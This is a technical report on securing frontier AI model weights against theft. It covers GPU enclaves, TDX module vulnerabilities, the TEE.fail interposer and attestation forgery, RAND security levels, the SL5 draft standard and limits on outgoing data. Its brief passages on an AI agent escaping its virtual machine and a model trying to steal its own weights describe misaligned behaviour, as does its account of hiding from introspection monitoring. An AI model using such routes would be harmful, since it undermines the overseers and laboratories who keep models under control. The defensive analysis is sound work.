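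The virtual machine also needs proof that it is connected to a genuine GPU. Nvidia builds a secret identity key into each chip, and the GPU combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A program in the virtual machine checks this signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of the first certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also uses one Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and another to download the expected measurements. The GPU's report can hold 64 measurements, and the program rejects the GPU if one doesn't match.

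These checks depend on Nvidia at every stage. Anyone who stole its signing keys might be able to make malicious firmware pass as genuine. Nvidia is therefore part of the trusted computing base even when the cloud company isn't.

After these checks, access controls rather than encryption protect the weights in GPU memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the protected region can take up about 90% of that memory. The memory is in the same package as the chip, and Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to read its internal signals.

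### Weaknesses in the link between processor and GPU

The GPU can't directly access the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary host memory. The sender encrypts or signs the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts or verifies it. The host can read everything in the buffer, so the protection depends on the software handling each piece of data correctly.

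Gu and colleagues found six ways data crosses this link and reported weaknesses in five of them. The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU System Processor but not the message headers, so the host can use the headers to follow the driver's activity and sometimes infer the type of command. The host can also change the markers that show which message comes next, which could cause the GPU to repeat, skip or reorder commands.

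The host may also be able to estimate how much data is moving between the driver and this processor by timing the transfers. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes.

Another weakness concerns wiping GPU memory before reuse. The driver signs the wipe commands, so the host can read them but can't alter them undetected. The message that reports completion has no protection, because the Secure Processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it. A host that forged this message might cause the driver to treat memory as wiped before it actually was.

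These are fairly minor leaks, and the researchers did not report extracting any weights through them. They disclosed the weaknesses to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers as well. Their tests used driver versions 550 and 570, so later versions may behave differently.

The sixth path is the most important for weights, but the researchers could examine it least. Programs use Nvidia's CUDA software to send weights and other data to the GPU, and much of that software is closed-source. The researchers saw it request encryption keys and call a standard encryption library, which suggests that it protects the data. But they could not follow the data all the way, so they listed the data's secrecy and integrity as unknown.

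They couldn't inspect the GPU's internal firmware either. Nvidia's patents attribute attestation to the Secure Processor, while a company presentation attributes it to the Foundation Security Processor. The discrepancy doesn't matter much for security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU, but it shows how little outsiders can verify.

Newer hardware should eventually make the staging buffer unnecessary. The processor and GPU would automatically encrypt all traffic between them, and a GPU that passed attestation could access the virtual machine's private memory directly. Linux gained initial support for this in version 6.19, but the notes for Nvidia's driver 590 still described staging buffers for both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. Direct access might also make attacks like GPUBreach more damaging. In GPUBreach, an attacker who controlled the GPU could write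 only to the host memory that the IOMMU left open, but with direct access a similar attack might also reach private memory.

### Several GPUs and the cost in speed

A frontier model needs many GPUs, but confidential mode on the researchers' eight-GPU machine supported only one at a time. Nvidia has since added a mode for several GPUs. It encrypts traffic over PCIe but leaves NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs, unencrypted to avoid slowing them down. Nvidia expected to add NVLink encryption with Blackwell.

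While a model answers requests, its weights normally stay on the GPUs that loaded them, and the GPUs mainly exchange intermediate results. Someone who tapped NVLink would therefore be more likely to learn about users' requests than to obtain all the weights, though they might get some if the software moved parts of the model between GPUs.

The extra encryption mainly slows data transfers, not calculations. The weights cross from the CPU to the GPU once, when the model loads. After that, the link carries mostly text, which is much smaller. A service that often swaps models in and out of GPU memory would lose more time.

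*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes enclaves in general as running at near-native speed, and contrasts them with a purely cryptographic method that can run several hundred times slower than normal on large models. This general description doesn't show how much speed a laboratory would lose on a particular model and set of GPUs. Gekker and colleagues still list benchmarks for different hardware, models and workloads as work to be done.

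### A flaw inside the enclave

An enclave would limit what an attacker could gain from Januscape or PwnEscape, because root access to the host or leaked host memory should not expose the unencrypted weights.

The flaws in Triton and vLLM would be just as dangerous inside an enclave. The serving program has to run there, and the hardware decrypts memory for it, so an attacker who takes over the program can read that memory too. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the program is an approved version, which can still contain flaws.

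The key service therefore has to stop approving a version once someone finds a serious flaw in it. Otherwise, a hostile administrator could start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Withdrawing approval quickly doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported, or against attacks on the enclave hardware itself.

Enclaves can also make a break-in harder to detect. On an ordinary host, security software in the hypervisor can examine a virtual machine's memory from outside, a method called virtual machine introspection. An attacker with full control of the virtual machine can turn off monitoring programs inside it but cannot turn off introspection. A confidential virtual machine prevents the hypervisor from reading its memory, so an attacker inside can hide from introspection.

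The host can measure how much data leaves the machine even if it can't read the data, so limits on outgoing traffic still work.

### RealmEye and monitoring from inside the trusted hardware

Qu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences propose RealmEye, a way to restore this monitoring on Arm processors. A small piece of trusted software, the Realm Management Monitor, manages Arm's confidential virtual machines and can read their memory, which the hypervisor can't. RealmEye adds the monitoring to this software, so it doesn't need a program inside the virtual machine or hypervisor access to the machine's memory.

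RealmEye pauses the virtual machine, examines its kernel and encrypts the results for the machine's owner, so the hypervisor passes them on but can't read them. One check follows the kernel's list of running programs, which can include programs an attacker has hidden from ordinary tools. Another tests whether the kernel's table of system calls still points to the kernel's code, since attackers often redirect these entries to hide their activity.

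A hostile hypervisor could warn an attacker inside the virtual machine that a check was coming, so that the attacker could temporarily undo their changes. RealmEye can therefore choose when to run checks without telling the hypervisor. 00SEVen, an earlier system for AMD processors, relies on the hypervisor to pass on each request, so the hypervisor knows when to expect a check.

When tested with Diamorphine, a publicly available rootkit (software that hides an intruder's activity by altering the kernel), RealmEye found both the hidden program and the two altered system calls. It raised no false alarms on a clean system. Checking a list of 50 programs took about 1.2 million processor cycles, while finding and checking the system-call table took about 192 million.

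These figures come from a simulator that didn't model the processor's caches, so they don't show how long the checks would take on a real machine. No commercial processor with Arm's design was available. The prototype also used an encryption key written directly into its code, which a real system would have to replace with one agreed through attestation.

Detecting one rootkit is limited evidence that RealmEye would protect weights. An attacker who took over the serving program could read the weights without hiding a program or altering the kernel, and neither check would detect that. RealmEye also adds code to the most trusted part of the system, where a mistake could expose every confidential virtual machine on the host. It doesn't currently work on Nvidia systems with Intel or AMD processors. Qu and colleagues think a similar design could work with Intel's TDX, but know of no public attempt.

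### How specialists rank confidential computing

Gekker and colleagues surveyed specialists about which work on AI security matters most. They began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other specialists estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing work on each one.

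Developing confidential computing for production use ranked fourth in importance, with a score of 42.73. But its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects for which the authors published detailed scores. They calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

A project with nine existing efforts therefore gets a tenth of the score of an otherwise identical project with none. The low score suggests that confidential computing is difficult, that many groups are already working on it, or both. It doesn't show that enclaves protect weights poorly. A public collection of AI security resources ranked first in cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, although its importance score was only 8.75.

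The exact importance ranking is also less reliable than it looks. A rating of 5 counted as 100 points and a rating of 4 as only 10, so a single vote could make a large difference. For example, 11 people would produce a score of 42.73 if four chose 5 and seven chose 4. With one more 5, confidential computing would have ranked first, and with one fewer, it would have fallen close to the bottom of the top ten. Still, the specialists largely agreed that confidential computing was important, since their original ratings varied less for it than for any of the other 19 projects.

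Three of the agenda's 12 authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which wrote the 2025 paper with Anthropic. The company sells security services to AI laboratories and could benefit from some of the recommendations. The agenda discloses this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the results.

The specialists ranked a more ambitious form of hardware protection, the secure weight module, eighth. It would store the weights and run the model inside a single tamper-resistant device, without a general-purpose operating system or GPU driver. Gekker and colleagues argue that existing enclaves depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights, so a simpler device would give attackers fewer opportunities. They expect the module to take several years to build. Even with the module in place, an attacker could use the model's answers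 to train an imitation of it.

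## How enclaves have been broken: the TDX code review and TEE.fail

Researchers have broken server enclaves in two ways. Some found errors in the privileged code that separates a confidential virtual machine from its host. Others attached equipment to a server and recorded the traffic between the processor and its memory. Updates can fix the code, but they can't change how the chips encrypt memory, which the second attack exploits.

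### What the TDX module does

Confidential virtual machines on Intel processors rely on a program called the TDX module, which controls the hypervisor's access to guests' private data, much as AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine does. The module also sets the keys the hardware uses to encrypt each guest's memory. An error in the module could expose every confidential virtual machine on the host.

Google engineers reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module with Intel's help in mid-2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) reports that its source code is about 2 megabytes of C. Version 1.5 has 34,862 more lines than version 1.0, an increase about four times the size of the seL4 kernel. The added code mainly supports nested guests and live migration, which moves a running guest to another machine.

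The reviewers found five vulnerabilities. One let a hostile host take full control of a guest, and the other four could leak the module's own memory. CRN's *Intel* also reports 35 less serious weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

### A setting that changed during migration

Every confidential virtual machine has a debug setting that, when on, gives the host full access to the guest's memory. It must be off for any guest that holds secrets. When a guest migrates, the module on the destination machine imports the guest's settings and checks that debugging is off.

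The import takes a while, so the module can pause it to let the host do other work. The module updated the guest's status only at the end of the import, so during a pause the guest was still marked as not set up. The host could therefore call the function for setting up a new guest and switch debugging on. Debugging could stay on even if that function rejected the request because of another setting. The import then continued without a second check.

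This flaw, CVE-2025-30513, is a time-of-check to time-of-use error, like PwnEscape. In 2024, a review by Microsoft and Intel found that the module did not verify that an imported guest was allowed to migrate, and part of the check that CVE-2025-30513 bypassed seems to come from the fix for that earlier flaw.

The attack would come after attestation, when the guest's owner had already checked the machine and released secrets to it. It didn't require a second machine, because a hostile host could start a migration to itself and keep reading the guest's memory without completing the migration. If the guest was serving a model, the host could have read the storage key for the weights or the key that the guest shares with the GPU.

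Intel fixed the flaw by adding a new status for guests whose import has started. The function that sets up new guests rejects any guest with that status.

Only guests that allowed migration were vulnerable, and Google says it had never enabled the feature in production. The attestation statement shows whether a guest allows migration, so a key service can refuse to release weights to one that does. A laboratory would lose little by disallowing migration, because it can start another copy of its serving program instead of moving a running one.

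### Would Rust have prevented the five flaws?

Swidowski and colleagues recommend rewriting the module in a memory-safe language, which they say would have nearly eliminated memory errors. They also suggest that Intel let other companies write their own versions. But most of the five vulnerabilities were not ordinary memory errors:

| Flaw | Kind of error | Would safe Rust have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
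| CVE-2025-30513 | Setting changed after the check | Probably not |
| CVE-2025-32007 | Out-of-bounds read | Yes |
| CVE-2025-32467 | Speculative read through a pointer that was never set | Perhaps |
| CVE-2025-27572 | Speculative read past a range check | No |
| CVE-2025-27940 | Speculative read past a range check | No |

The out-of-bounds read came from the module's count of the bytes remaining in a message. The count could fall below zero and wrap around to almost 4 GB, which let the module read up to 8 KB past the end of the message. Rust would have stopped the module at the first invalid read. That would probably have shut down every confidential guest on the machine, but Intel's threat model doesn't guarantee that guests keep running, since a hostile host can always switch them off.

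The three speculative reads happen because modern processors save time by predicting the result of a check and continuing before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the work, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can measure. Attacks of this type are known as Spectre. The processor can also run ahead of Rust's bounds checks, so programmers in either language have to add an instruction that makes it wait. One of the three flaws also involved a pointer that the program had never set, which safe Rust doesn't allow.

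Rust's types would have helped less against the migration flaw than against the Firecracker bug. A programmer could give a partly imported guest its own type, but the host makes each request separately, and the module has to infer the guest's state from stored data. That data didn't record that an import had begun, so the module would have used the wrong type.

### Why reviewers keep finding flaws

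This was at least the third outside review of TDX. In its first review, Google Project Zero (2023) confirmed ten vulnerabilities in version 1.0 before Intel shipped it. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes six more in version 1.5, four of them in live migration.

One of those six was a circular chain of trust. A separate helper program protects a guest's data during migration, and the attestation statement is supposed to show whether that helper is genuine. But the module built the statement from some of the data the helper protected. A hostile host could have supplied its own helper and altered that data to make a malicious guest look like a customer's. The malicious guest could then have requested that customer's secrets from a key service.

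After the Google review, Intel (2026) published another high-severity advisory on August 11 for flaws in the module. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026), these flaws could let a privileged attacker on the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a guest's memory. Google had already updated its own servers.

Reviewers found these flaws before any known attack, although Google could check only its own customers for signs of one. The repeated problems with live migration support the case for removing unneeded code. Swidowski and colleagues note that a customer who never uses a feature can still be exposed to flaws in it. They want Intel to let operators switch features off for the whole machine and to show this in the attestation statement.

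AI reduced the work needed for the latest search. The reviewers used Google's Gemini model to look for Spectre flaws in 97 of the module's functions. This took about five hours and produced about 200 reports, nearly half of them duplicates. People then spent three days narrowing these to 16 plausible cases. Intel had already fixed nine, two were not exploitable on current processors, and the other five were new and led to the three Spectre entries in the table. Gemini was less reliable on ordinary memory errors and sometimes missed a bounds check on the line before the supposed mistake.

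Customers also have to wait for repairs. Intel supplied the corrected module between September and December 2025 but kept the flaws secret until February 10, 2026, because cloud companies need months to test such a change. It did not begin the process that marks older versions as out of date in attestation statements until that day. A key service can require the newer version from that point on, but a running guest gets no notice when the software beneath it changes.

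### What encrypted memory reveals

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that doesn't depend on a flaw in the TDX module. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing between them.

The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted data). An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise it when it appears again.

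Suppose a program processes a secret key two bits at a time, and writes each pair of bits to the same address. There are only four possible pairs. If the observer has already seen the program write each of them in a known order, they can make a dictionary:

| Data written | Ciphertext on the memory bus |
|---|---|
| 00 | 8C41 |
| 01 | 3F07 |
| 10 | D19A |
| 11 | 62E5 |

When the program processes the secret key, the observer records D19A, 3F07, D19A, 62E5. Looking these values up in the dictionary gives the key, 10 01 10 11, without breaking the encryption. If the hardware mixed in a fresh number at every write, the same data would look different each time and the dictionary would be useless.

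Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 MB. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to protect up to 1 TB. The server design also dropped the protection against someone altering memory or restoring old contents.

### The cost and the keys

The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this type of attack. The researchers used second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals), and built the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

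Besides the device, an attacker needs control of the server's operating system and has to open the server, which probably means shutting it down first. The device could observe only one memory channel, and an Intel server with TDX has at least 16, although The Hacker News (2025) describes the device as able to inspect all memory traffic. The researchers changed the kernel to send the data they wanted over the channel they were observing. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache, and controlled the enclave's progress to record at the right moment.

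With this setup, the researchers attacked the Intel enclave that all of the company's attestation depends on. When the enclave signs something, it processes a secret number in small pieces, and each piece determines which entry it reads from a table. The researchers built a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries, matched the enclave's reads against it, and recovered the signing key from a single signature. Intel's own system rated the machine as fully up to date.

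TEE.fail also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key is, which defeats timing attacks but doesn't hide repeated ciphertext.

Two related attacks worked on older servers with DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on current DDR5 servers. WireTap, by the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers, passively recorded memory traffic to build the same kind of dictionary against SGX, Intel's technology for enclaves smaller than a whole virtual machine. Battering RAM, by a separate team, also attacked SGX with a physical interposer.

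### How a GPU without protection passes as protected

The stolen Intel key lets an attacker sign a false statement that a confidential virtual machine is running on genuine hardware. The attacker can sign a new statement whenever a key service requests one, so checking that it is recent doesn't expose the forgery.

The service also expects a statement from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine statement from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. Software in the confidential virtual machine is supposed to check which GPU it is connected to, but an attacker who can forge the virtual machine's statement can avoid this check by not running the machine at all. The researchers ran two applications this way, one of them an interface to a language model, and both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

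Used against a laboratory's model, this attack would make the key service send the storage key for the weights to an ordinary computer. The attacker would still need the encrypted files and a network connection to the key service, but not physical access to the laboratory's servers. A key stolen from one Intel machine can sign statements for any other, so the attacker could buy a server and extract a key from it at home.

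The interposer is less useful for copying weights directly. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the dictionary method as one for data with low entropy, meaning few likely values. The hardware encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight weights at 16 bits per weight, so there are far too many possible blocks for a dictionary. The weights also spend most of their time in GPU memory, which the interposer can't observe.

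### Attacks aimed at the model itself

An earlier attack, *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), did target weights. It used the ciphertext of a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor to generate working weights for the neural network inside it. The attack needed no interposer because, at the time, a hostile hypervisor could read a guest's encrypted memory. It produced more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77% to 97% accuracy in tests.

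A set of weights that performs well could be valuable to a thief even if it isn't an exact copy. But a language model with a trillion weights is a much harder target than a network with one narrow task. HyperTheft also depends on the calculations taking place in the processor's memory, whereas frontier models run on GPUs.

*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same leak to recover the data that users sent to a network. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights from Intel's SGX in a different way, through the functions that a network applies to its intermediate results. Programmers had hardened encryption libraries against such leaks but had paid less attention to machine learning libraries. AMD added Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory, but TEE.fail got around it by reading the memory bus.

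The TDXRay attack, published in 2026, doesn't need physical access. Its developers, at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, say that a hostile cloud host can infer sensitive data by observing how a guest uses shared parts of the processor, such as the cache. In its own *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replies that programs inside the enclave can prevent this if they follow its guidelines. Whoever writes the serving software must therefore provide the protection, and the SGX result suggests that machine learning programmers often don't.

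### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD accept that TEE.fail works but don't regard it as a failure of their products. Intel says physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

The two companies had stated this limit before the attack, so their reply is consistent with their earlier position. But the limit conflicts with a common description of what enclaves are for. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that an enclave can keep a cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. That holds for the provider's software and remote staff, but not for a provider willing to physically modify its hardware.

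A laboratory that owns its data centre can reasonably accept the exclusion of physical attacks, because it decides who may enter. Its enclaves mainly protect against stolen passwords and hostile administrators. TEE.fail requires both access to the hardware and control of the operating system, so the laboratory can make the attack harder by never giving both to one person. But if its key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can still use a key stolen elsewhere to forge an attestation, and the laboratory's physical security won't prevent this.

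Because of the exclusion, a laboratory that rents machines still has to trust the cloud company. A large provider has strong commercial reasons not to attack its customers, and can separate the staff who handle hardware from those who run the software. But the laboratory can't easily check that the provider does this. It also can't rule out that a government will order the provider to cooperate, or that a technician and an administrator will collude.

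The exclusion matters most when a laboratory sends weights to a data centre abroad or to a customer's premises. The people who control the building may be the ones the laboratory wants to keep out, and they can take as long as they like. The closest evidence comes from blockchain services, some of which let anyone join with a server that passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of several such services, including one with a market value of about $57 million. The low price changes little for a foreign state, which could already afford $170,000. Attestation by current processors is not enough reason to send frontier weights to a place the laboratory would not otherwise trust.

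### New chips, guards and locks

Some of the remedies are available now, while others require new processors:

| Remedy | What it stops | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption that changes with every write | Dictionaries of ciphertext | New processors |
| A list of processors that may receive keys | Forged statements signed with keys from other machines | A change to the key service, and guards for the listed machines |
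| Proof that a machine is in a particular data centre | Machines in an attacker's possession | A trusted operator, and guards at the site |
| Locked racks and regular inspections | Interposers | Guards and locks |
| A minimum version of the TDX module | Known errors in the module | Firmware updates and a rule in the key service |

The list of approved processors is probably the most worthwhile measure for a laboratory, because it knows exactly which machines should hold its weights. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are already introducing such lists or location checks. Neither measure helps if someone can physically open an approved machine, so both depend on the guards.

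Better memory encryption will take longer because the hardware would have to store extra information for each block of memory and update it at every write, which is hard to do quickly for a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say this needs more research. Intel has told them it cannot change the encryption in existing processors through microcode, the updatable instructions inside the chip. Servers that a laboratory buys today will therefore need physical protection for as long as they hold weights or keys.

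## Security levels for state attackers: RAND, the SL5 standard and where laboratories stand

The TEE.fail attack requires someone inside the building, so stopping it depends on guards and staff as well as chips. A 2024 RAND framework covers these defences together and estimates how much of each a laboratory needs against a given attacker. Its labels, such as SL3 and SL5, are now the usual way to describe how well a laboratory protects its weights.

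### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and matches each class with a security level. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main requirements for the weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption and access control | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Storage only on servers, with keys in a key-management system | Not specified |
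| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders and industrial spies | A few central copies on dedicated machines, and restricted interfaces for staff | 2 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate systems, hardware limits on output, and enclaves | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and formally verified key hardware | 8 |

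An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if all the others fail.

To develop the levels, the researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. The experts rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. The security level for each class had to include measures against every vector that scored above 1 for that class. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a laboratory that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

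From SL3 upwards, even authorised staff can't simply read the weights. RAND suggests letting them use functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns tokens. The reviewers have to consider repeated use, because someone could extract the whole model through a function that returns one weight at a time. RAND also suggests letting staff run any code in an environment that restricts how much data leaves it, or work freely in an isolated room from which nobody may remove a storage device.

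At SL4, hardware must enforce the limit on outgoing data for every connection. The weights must also be kept in an enclave that resists physical attack. GPU enclaves in 2024 did not meet this requirement, and neither did the processors tested in TEE.fail. SL5 also requires the weights to be kept on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers. RAND says protecting those copies at SL5 needs more research, and recommends developing a specialised device for it.

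### Routes that bypass isolation

Many of the 38 vectors don't require a flaw in a kernel, hypervisor or enclave. Four involve stolen or misused credentials, three involve suppliers, and five involve people, for example through bribery or a spy placed among job applicants. These 12 make up almost a third of the list, and the seven kinds of physical intrusion bring the total to 19, or half. The count is a rough guide, because an attacker who starts with a stolen password may still use a kernel flaw to gain further access.

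Recruiting an insider can be easier than it sounds because, as RAND points out, a foreign agency doesn't have to reveal who it is. If an employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, the recruiter can claim to be working to slow it down. If the employee wants money, the recruiter can offer payment for testing a new product.

A laboratory may also have an extra copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, perhaps left over from an old experiment. An attacker could steal that copy without having to break into the well-protected servers.

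Isolation still limits such an attacker. A bribed researcher who can reach the weights only through a restricted interface can't copy the file in an afternoon. But a laboratory that spent its whole security budget on the hypervisor would leave attackers many easier ways to steal the weights.

The public record may also understate what states can do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

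### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to the Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, supported the rating on the record, saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Rosen now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which campaigns for stronger data centre security, so she is not a neutral source.

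Both companies replied to the *Financial Times*, and neither disputed the rating in the replies reported by Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more against advanced state threats and called the protection of leading models a national security issue. OpenAI said the security of its models was a priority and that it used many layers of protection, some of them based on AI.

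Anthropic had already admitted much of this in a risk report in August. According to the Free Press Journal, the company considered its measures insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. This admission is better evidence than the anonymous sources, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

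The rating is imprecise. RAND describes its levels as a guide, not a complete standard or compliance regime. The press summaries identify neither the assessors nor the missing measures, so a company that falls just short of SL3 could have one gap or twenty.

If the rating is roughly right, the two companies can probably stop most criminals but not a determined state. States also have a growing reason to steal models. In the same week, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though it said in a joint statement with other officials that the risk was not immediate and widespread. A state that stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them.

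### What the SL5 standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

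The draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so their design has no internet connection and serves no outside customers.

This isolated network contains smaller ones called Weight Enclaves. A Weight Enclave is a group of machines in one building, not a protected area inside a processor as the name might suggest. Only these machines can access the weights directly. They run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run new code on them interactively.

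Experiments designed by AI models run outside the Weight Enclave but within the isolated network, in confined physical or virtual machines. If an AI agent escaped from its virtual machine through a flaw like Januscape, it would reach a research computer, not one that holds the weights. It would then have to attack the enclave across a network connection that carries little data out.

The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms containing secret information. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Shielding blocks the radio signals that equipment gives off, which an attacker could use to reconstruct data. Wireless devices are forbidden, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must reduce a signal's power to one ten-billionth of its original level.

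A laboratory may connect several such buildings, but every link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. A laboratory may not connect two Weight Enclaves directly over a network. To move a model from one to the other, someone has to carry it on an encrypted disk.

The first version of the standard concentrates on requirements that take years to meet. A chip company can't add a security feature to a processor after sending the design to the factory, and a laboratory can't quickly turn an ordinary data centre into a shielded one. Later versions will add requirements that laboratories can meet quickly. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

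### What present hardware can't do

The draft treats the GPU as a separate security zone that must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. Data would arrive encrypted, and the GPU would block the host's access before decrypting it. Current products fall short in several ways:

| Requirement | Present situation |
|---|---|
| The GPU itself decides who can read its memory | Nvidia's Blackwell relies on an enclave in the host's processor |
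| The GPU runs only signed code | Blackwell's code checks also rely on that enclave |
| Approved operations can't leak data when combined | No current product prevents this |
| The GPU's cores and memory resist tampering | Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models |

The least familiar problem is that approved operations can be unsafe in combination. Suppose one operation copies part of the weights into a temporary buffer, and another sends the contents of that buffer to the host. Each has a valid signature and is harmless in normal use, but a hostile host could run them in sequence to extract the weights.

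Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible solutions. The GPU's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, a laboratory could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination leaks data. The laboratory would not need the chip company's help for this, but it would complicate the laboratory's software. It is unclear whether either method would work for everything a laboratory does with its models.

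The draft has some gaps unrelated to chips. It requires all outside data to be checked for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method reliably detects such content when it comes from a skilled attacker. The draft also has no measures specifically for a model that tries to steal its own weights, although many of the measures against states would help.

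### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who has defeated every other defence still has to move the weights out of the building. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows this down whether or not anyone has noticed the attack. Software can't raise the limit, so even an attacker with administrator rights on every server couldn't raise it. Training data can still enter at full speed.

The time needed to send a file out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A 1 TB file contains 8 trillion bits, so sending it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit, or 1 billion bits, per second and 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit, or 1 million bits, per second.

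| Limit | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 GB per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The last two limits come from RAND's examples. At SL4, RAND suggests allowing 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 50 GB for a 1 TB model. The 400 KB per hour limit is for a server on which researchers can run any code.

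A low bandwidth limit also makes monitoring easier. At 1 megabit per second, a day's traffic is at most about 11 GB, which a laboratory can store and examine.

The 100 GB column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. A model stored at 16 bits per weight often still works well at 4 bits, which reduces 1 TB to 250 GB. Many models also consist of separate parts, called experts, only a few of which process each token. RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. Copying a quarter of 250 GB would take less than six days at 1 megabit per second. RAND therefore recommends setting limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size. The compression research by Brown, Rivera and colleagues suggests that the margin may need to be even larger.

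Limiting each connection gives little protection if there are many of them. If 20 sites each held a copy and could each send 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controlled them all could take a different twentieth of the copy from each and have 1 TB in less than five days. Staff quotas have the same weakness. RAND suggests that up to 50 researchers might each export 1 GB a month. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could export a 250 GB copy in five months. A laboratory therefore has to limit the total across all sites and accounts, including data on disks that people carry out.

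A model is useful only if its answers can leave the system, so an attacker who controlled the serving program could hide weights in this legitimate traffic. Suppose a commercial service sends out a million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each. That is 32 megabits per second, enough to carry 1 TB in three days. If the attacker replaced only 1% of the traffic with weights, stealing the full 1 TB file would take about 290 days, and stealing a 100 GB version would take 29. Limiting outgoing data to 50 GB per year would allow the service only about 400 tokens per second, enough for ten users who each receive 40 tokens per second.

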